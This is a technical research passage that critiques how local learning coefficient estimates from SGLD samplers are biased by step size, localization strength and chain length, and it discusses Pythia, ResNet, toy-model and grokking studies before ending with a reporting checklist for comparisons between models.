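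The error bars on an LLC curve can also be misleading. For the regression transformers, Hoogland and colleagues plotted the standard deviation across ten chains, which was large. When they repeated the whole estimate with different sampler seeds, the standard deviation was only 4.2, averaged over training. The second figure better describes the uncertainty in the plotted curve, because each point is an average of ten chains. If the chains are independent, a standard deviation of 4.2 for the average implies about 13 for a single chain.

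With separate seeds, the difference between two checkpoints' estimates would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 × √2, or 5.9. A change of 5 between two checkpoints would then be hard to distinguish from sampling noise, but using the same seeds for both could make it detectable. With either choice of seeds, the standard deviation leaves out bias and the variation between training runs. For Shirodkar and Narayanan's modular-addition networks, the variation between training runs was several times larger than the sampling error.

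The Pythia sweep instead used the same minibatch order for both chains at each checkpoint, so the chains differ only because of the injected noise. Averaging them therefore doesn't reduce the minibatch noise. But each chain cycled through the same 16 batches of eight strings. For heads and MLP blocks, 160 updates make exactly ten passes, so every string counts equally in the average loss.

### LLC drift without a rank jump

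A forum post from 2026 used the toy model of superposition to test whether changes in the LLC reveal new structure forming in a network. It looked for a late jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures roughly how many independent directions the matrix uses. In one clean case, the rank stayed near 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs with the same configuration followed this pattern. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC estimate at the jump was consistently higher than at random points in the same run.

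The author then varied the sparsity, which normally means the probability that a feature is absent from an input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and had no rank jump, but its LLC estimate drifted about three times as much during training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7. The author concluded that LLC drift doesn't track the formation of structure.

A rough calculation shows that the sampler settings could explain the factor of three, although the post does not list the step size, nβ, γ or chain length. Each feature is present in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and in 30% at 0.7. The part of the loss that comes from a single feature and the curvature of that part are therefore both about 2.3 times larger at the lower sparsity. The part that comes from interference between two features is about 5.4 times larger, because both features must be present.

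If localization dominates the estimate, the estimate is proportional to curvature. The same movement of the weights could then produce between 2.3 and 5.4 times as much drift at the lower sparsity, even though multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change its LLC. A step size that is too large would widen the gap further. The factor of three is therefore weak evidence about the LLC itself. Still, an LLC estimate can change a lot without a rank jump, so drift alone doesn't show that a jump has happened.

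Neubauer and Assis provide some evidence that sparsity affects the estimate directly. They trained 4,000 versions of the toy model at ten sparsities and estimated every LLC with a batch size of 300 and a step size of 0.001, chosen by grid search. Half of the networks started from the same hexagonal solution. After 13 epochs of one update each, these networks had had little time to diverge, but their LLC estimates still varied with sparsity and were highest at a sparsity of 0.892.

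The change in the loss function probably caused most of that variation. A lower sparsity increases the curvature, but the hexagon is also no longer the best solution, so the network starts on a slope. Those two effects could produce a peak in the middle. Neubauer and Assis advise readers to ignore the absolute values and compare LLC changes only within one sparsity. The forum post's comparison of drift at 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't meet that condition, but its comparison of a rank jump with other points in the same run does.

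Evaluating all the networks on one fixed loss wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because a network trained at one sparsity would often be on a slope of the loss for another. In the toy model, the best solution is a hexagon at sparsities of 0.964 and above, a pentagon at 0.938 and a variety of 4-gons at 0.811. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses one fixed loss for agents trained with different hyperparameters, but those hyperparameters don't change which weights are global minima.

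A better test would repeat the forum experiment at several values of γ and ε, adjusting nβ to offset the change in how often features appear. If the drift at 0.3 were still three times larger in every run, the settings would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

### Conclusions that survive a shared bias

Suppose every estimate in a run equals bλ + c, where λ is the true LLC and b and c are the same at each checkpoint, with b positive. The estimates then keep the correct order, and their peaks, troughs and plateaus occur at the correct checkpoints. But b changes the size of every rise and fall, and c changes the ratios between estimates. For example, suppose the true LLC rises from 100 to 120. If localization lowers both estimates by 20 and the step size then inflates them by 15%, they become 92 and 115, so a 20% rise appears as a 25% rise.

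In the MNIST experiment, γ affected the size of the late change in the ordinary estimate but not its direction. The experiment repeated the estimates at four localization widths, each twice the previous one, so γ fell fourfold each time. The ordinary estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 for every network at every width, but the average rise was 48 at the narrowest width and 121, 261 and 417 at the others.

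Hoogland and colleagues mainly use the timing of changes in the LLC. They smooth the LLC curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place stage boundaries where the slope is close to zero. A clear peak or trough would still appear if the estimates at all checkpoints shared a bias. A brief pause during a long rise is a less reliable boundary, because whether it counts as one depends on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance for a nonzero slope.

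Hoogland and colleagues also trained five copies of the two-layer language model with different seeds. The first four stages appeared in every copy, but the fifth stage split into further stages in only three copies. Because the estimates were noisy late in training, they drew no conclusions from the extra stages.

The LLC estimate can also stay level while the network is still changing, because the settings can make the estimate insensitive to some changes. Shirodkar and Narayanan followed 30 networks learning a parity task. After the networks began to generalize, a gradient-based measure of how strongly one direction affected the network fell by about 14 orders of magnitude, while the LLC estimate stayed level. If the direction's curvature was already well below γ/(nβ), the direction contributed almost nothing to the estimate before or after the fall.

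Repeating the estimate at only a few checkpoints from before, during and after the change of interest can test whether the bias is shared. Halving ε while doubling the burn-in and the number of draws tests the step-size bias. In the example where curvature rises from 1 to 3, this shrinks the false rise from 1.35 to 0.23, whereas a real rise would remain. Changing γ by a factor of at least three in each direction tests localization, and a larger batch tests gradient noise. If the change keeps its sign and timing in all these runs, it is reasonable to assume a shared bias for that part of the curve.

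For an important result, it is safer to repeat the whole curve at several settings, as *From Global to Local* did for one attention head with four step sizes. A claim about how networks generally develop also needs several training runs.

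## Comparing different models when the step size must change

Networks of different sizes often can't share a step size, because a step that suits the smaller network can make chains diverge in the larger one. Changing the step size ε does not change the target distribution, unlike changing nβ or γ, so it is harmless if every chain reaches equilibrium and the steps are small enough. In practice, it is hard to show that chains with different step sizes have equilibrated equally well.

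### Nine Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of nine Pythia language models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest. They used the same target settings, γ = 300 and nβ = 30, for every model, along with four chains and batches of 32. They used smaller step sizes for larger models and shorter chains for the largest ones.

The last two columns of the table are calculated for plain SGLD. They show how many steps the localization term takes to have an effect, and the variance in a flat direction at the end of the chain as a fraction of its long-run value.

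| Model size (weights) | ε | Steps | 1/(εγ) | Share of long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 10⁻³ | 200 | 3 | 100% |
| 31 and 70 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 11 | 100% |
| 160 and 410 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 33 | 99.8% |
| 1 and 1.4 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 111 | 59% |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 333 | 26% |
| 6.9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1,111 | 9% |

By this calculation, the spring limits how far the chains spread in the five smallest models, and the short chain length limits it in the two largest. A shallow direction with the same curvature in every model would add about 12 times as much to the smallest model's estimate as to the largest model's. In the largest model, the chains would have time to settle only in directions with curvature above about 100.

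The actual chains used RMSProp preconditioning, which multiplies a weight's step by some factor G. The localization time then becomes 1/(εGγ). In the largest model, G would have to be at least 11 for the spring to take effect within 100 steps. In the smallest, the spring alone would make the chain diverge if G were above 13, and at G = 11 the variance would be nearly six times too large. So no single value of G would give good chains in both models.

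G probably differs between the models, and between weights in the same model, because it depends on gradient size. But if the gradients are much smaller than the preconditioner's stability constant, G is almost the same for every weight, and the sampler behaves like plain SGLD with a larger step size. The published settings include neither the stability constant nor the decay rate, so readers can't tell which case applies.

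Measuring the root-mean-square displacement of the weights at the end of a chain would largely settle the matter. In flat directions, the long-run value of this displacement is 1/√300, or 0.058, in every model, but a plain SGLD chain in the largest model would reach only 0.017.

### Estimates in the hundreds

Estimates of the local learning coefficient were in the hundreds for models with millions of weights and for those with billions. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic and list them among the problems with current practice.

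The loss scale may explain part of it. If noise reduced a network with a loss of 3 to uniform guessing, which has a loss of 10.8, its estimate at nβ = 30 would be 234, whatever its size. A network with a loss of 2.5 would get 249, so estimates would rise during training only because the starting loss falls. A damaged network can do worse than uniform guessing, so these values aren't strict upper limits, but the average loss of each model's chains would show how close the chains came to uniform guessing.

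The step size may also have affected the shape of some curves. The LLC rose smoothly with training in every model except the three smallest, which had the three largest step sizes. Urdshals and colleagues left one checkpoint of the 14-million-weight model out of several comparisons because its LLC estimate was very large. They suspect that the original training run was unstable there, but a sampling chain close to its stability limit could produce the same result. Repeating the estimate with half the step size and twice as many steps would help distinguish these explanations.

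### What the compression results establish

Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Within each model, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints. The linear fits, which excluded some checkpoints, had R² values of at least 0.98.

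These results are useful because quantization involves no Langevin sampler. They show that, within one model, checkpoints with higher estimates usually need finer rounding. Other tolerances gave similar curves. Checkpoints that tolerated less noise proportional to each weight also mostly had higher estimates, as expected.

The fits are weaker evidence that the estimate measures the LLC, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that plotting the critical number against the training step gives similar curves. A harder test would be whether the two quantities change together between neighbouring checkpoints. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applies such a test to a different pair, the total curvature of a component and the effect of removing it. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51,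 and much of that came from a trend shared across the model.

The theory behind the compression study also predicts a different relationship. For a loss tolerance δ, its leading term gives the number of bits needed per weight as

(λ/d) · log₂(1/δ).

The formula makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, linear in λ, while the fits use the number of intervals. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to distinguish. The predicted slope is a bigger problem. At δ = 0.5, one extra bit per weight requires λ to rise by d, which is twice the largest value λ can have in a non-degenerate model. For the 14-million-weight model, the formula predicts that a rise of 100 in the estimate adds 0.000007 bits per weight. The formula is meant for small tolerances, so it may not apply at δ = 0.5, but in that case the fits can't count as quantitative support for it.

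Urdshals and colleagues confine their claims to single models with constant settings, mainly because they don't fully understand how temperature affects the estimates. They assume that its effect doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints. They used the same nβ for all nine models but changed the step size and chain length, which is a further reason for their caution.

### One architecture, trained in different ways

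Lau and colleagues made an easier comparison. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. For each set of experiments they tuned the sampler in one calibration run, then used the same settings for every checkpoint of every network in the set. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

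Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished these networks.

The design rules out changes in the sampler settings as an explanation, but the same settings can still give a more accurate estimate for one network than for another. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. At ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, a chain of 3,000 steps settles only in directions with curvature above about 0.36. If a higher learning rate leads training to a flatter minimum, shallow directions contribute less to the estimate by the end of the chain. For example, halving a direction's curvature from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower its contribution from 0.20 to 0.12, although its true contribution is ½ in both cases. Running chains ten times longer would show how much of the pattern comes from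 these unsettled directions.

Lau and colleagues also removed negative estimates and divergent chains by hand. They say such cases were rare enough that they widened the error bars but did not change the curves. A count of these cases for each training setting would still help, since sharper minima should produce more divergent chains.

Their results with L² regularization, which penalises large weights during training, should be interpreted more cautiously. The chains used the loss without the penalty, so the trained weights were probably not at a minimum of that loss. A slope at the trained weights lowers the estimate, and a stronger penalty could make the slope steeper. Some of the reported fall in the LLC may therefore come from the slope.

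Comparisons of optimizers have the same problem with curvature. Lau and colleagues trained a network of 1.9 million weights 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which favours wide regions of low loss. Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, and the variation between repeats was small enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a flatter minimum would lower the estimate if the sampler had not equilibrated in some directions or the localization term restricted its movement along them.

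*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra et al., 2024) compares small image networks of several sizes trained with ordinary gradient descent and with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the local curvature. The networks trained with natural gradient descent had higher LLC estimates, but also a larger sum of curvatures, which could itself have raised the estimates.

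Saghir and colleagues don't report ε, nβ, γ or the chain length, so readers can't judge how large this effect might be. The ε in their figure captions is a constant in the optimizer. They also give log n as the typical value of β, but the usual rule is 1/log n. For a dataset of 60,000 images, the two differ by a factor of 121.

### Growth with width

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* compares networks of different sizes. It derives a formula for the LLC of a two-layer network that adds two numbers modulo p and squares the input to each hidden unit:

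λ = ½K(3p − 1),

where K is the number of hidden units. At p = 53, each unit adds 79 to the LLC. In the experiments, the final estimate rose linearly with both K and p.

The sampler settings were the same in every run, so retuning can't explain the trend. But we can't tell from a linear trend what the estimator is measuring. If each added unit has similar curvatures, the total curvature also grows linearly with width, and so does the estimate from a chain that has only partly settled. The slope could distinguish these cases, but in this study, absolute values are interpreted only up to an unknown scale.

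The size of the training set offers another test. The estimates at p = 53 use 1,123 training examples with 53 outputs each. The loss removes each output's average, which leaves about 59,500 independent terms. At a smooth solution with zero loss, the LLC can't exceed half that number, about 29,700. The formula reaches this limit at about 376 hidden units and gives about 80,900 for the study's main network of 1,024 units. If the estimate counts constrained directions in the training loss, it should therefore level off by about 376 units. Linear growth well beyond that width would suggest that the estimate follows total curvature instead.

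Networks whose true learning coefficient is known provide better evidence for keeping the settings constant. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tests two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden width r from 1 to 100. The true coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². With ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 2,000 steps for every network, the fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². Together, these terms are 11% to 13% below the true value at every width, so the bias was nearly a constant factor, as a comparison between models requires.

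The same work used these ε, γ and chain-length values for polynomials fitted to inputs from three intervals. The expected LLC is about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and lowest for the narrowest interval. The paper suggests that a restricted interval makes the model more degenerate. That can't be the reason when there are more distinct inputs than the polynomial's degree, because two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points.

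A narrower input interval reduces the curvature. The curvature for the coefficient of x¹⁰ is proportional to the average of x²⁰, which is about a million times smaller for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 than for inputs between −1 and 1. The true LLC is the same for both intervals, but the same sampler settings give different estimates because the sampler misses more of the shallow directions on the narrower one.

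### When constant settings mislead

In their grokking study, Cullen and colleagues conclude from a sweep over γ that comparisons need constant sampler settings. Lau and colleagues give the same rule for their ResNets but insist on tuning each size of linear network separately. Both recommendations are sound, because changing the settings can create a difference between two networks' estimates, and so can keeping an ε that is accurate for only one of them.

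Suppose model A has 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and model B has 1,000 directions of curvature 30. Both have a true LLC of 500. At nβ = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the quadratic formulas give long-run estimates of 508 for A and 2,001 for B. Reducing ε to 0.000034 for B alone lowers its estimate to 513. Here, using different step sizes makes the comparison fairer because the relative errors become nearly equal.

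But the smaller step also needs a longer chain. If each model has 1,000 additional directions of curvature 0.01, and we run 2,000 steps and discard the first half, these directions add about 235 to the estimate for A but only 24 to the estimate for B. Model B needs about 30 times as many steps for them to add as much to its estimate as they add to A's.

The retuned linear networks of Lau and colleagues came close to meeting this condition. Their chains could settle in curvatures down to about 0.02 in the smallest networks and 0.01 in the largest. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues reduced both the step size and the number of steps, so the total sampling time (ε times the number of steps) fell by a factor of 667. The good results on retuned linear networks therefore don't show that the Pythia estimates are comparable across sizes.

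LLC estimates can rank two models wrongly even when the samplers are equally accurate. For example, if one model has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.01, their true LLCs are 50 and 500. At nβ/γ = 0.1, the ratio used for Pythia, perfect samplers would return 4.5 and 0.5. At a ratio of 100, they would return 49.5 and 250. The ranking reverses because the shallow directions contribute very little to the estimate at the lower ratio.

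Estimates over a range of nβ/γ would reveal such a reversal. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* avoids running a new chain for every setting. It measures the curvatures of each component and uses them to calculate the quadratic part of the estimate at any temperature.

The effect of a fixed γ depends on the model because wider networks usually have smaller weights. If a typical weight is 1/√width, it is 0.088 at width 128 and 0.016 at width 4,096. With γ = 300, the long-run displacement of 0.058 is then about two-thirds of a typical weight in the narrower network and nearly four times a typical weight in the wider one. The Pythia-1B study avoids this in its later measurements by expressing each displacement as a multiple of the root-mean-square weight in the same tensor. This is reasonable for comparing sizes, but it defines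 a different target from a spring that is equally stiff for every weight.

### What a comparison should report

A defensible comparison uses one loss function, one dataset and one definition of the local posterior for every model, and shows that the samplers were about equally accurate. It should report the following:

- The target settings, nβ and γ, and any rescaling of the weights. If the loss can't be the same for every model, the report should explain why the estimates are still comparable.
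- The sampler settings for each model, including batch size, burn-in and thinning. Chen and colleagues print the step size beside each estimate, which makes differences easy to see. A preconditioned sampler also needs its decay rate and stability constant.
- How the settings were chosen. Carroll and colleagues provide a good example, with a settings table, the sweep over step sizes and the loss traces behind their choice of burn-in.
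- The average loss and the root-mean-square displacement at the end of the chains, which show whether the sampler moved similar distances in each model and whether it destroyed what the network had learned.
- The number of chains that diverged or gave negative estimates, listed separately for each model.
- A repeat for each model with half the step size and twice as many steps, and another with the original step size and a much longer chain. If two models have estimates of 300 and 360, and one of these repeats changes the second by 50, the difference of 60 isn't reliable.
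- The ranking at several values of nβ/γ. If it changes, the comparison holds only at the stated scale.
- The variation between networks trained from different seeds, as well as the variation between sampler runs.

It also helps to run linear networks of similar sizes with the same target settings and tuning procedure. If the estimates for small linear networks are 10% too low and those for large ones are 60% too low, the procedure isn't ready for comparing transformers of different sizes.

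These checks take a lot of compute for the largest models. One LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. If plain SGLD needed three localization times to settle, each chain would need about 3,300 steps, and a single checkpoint would take well over 100 GPU-hours. Running one long check on a single checkpoint of each model would still take much less compute than repeating the whole study. Without such a check, it is better to plot each model's curve separately and compare only when the curves change and in which direction.
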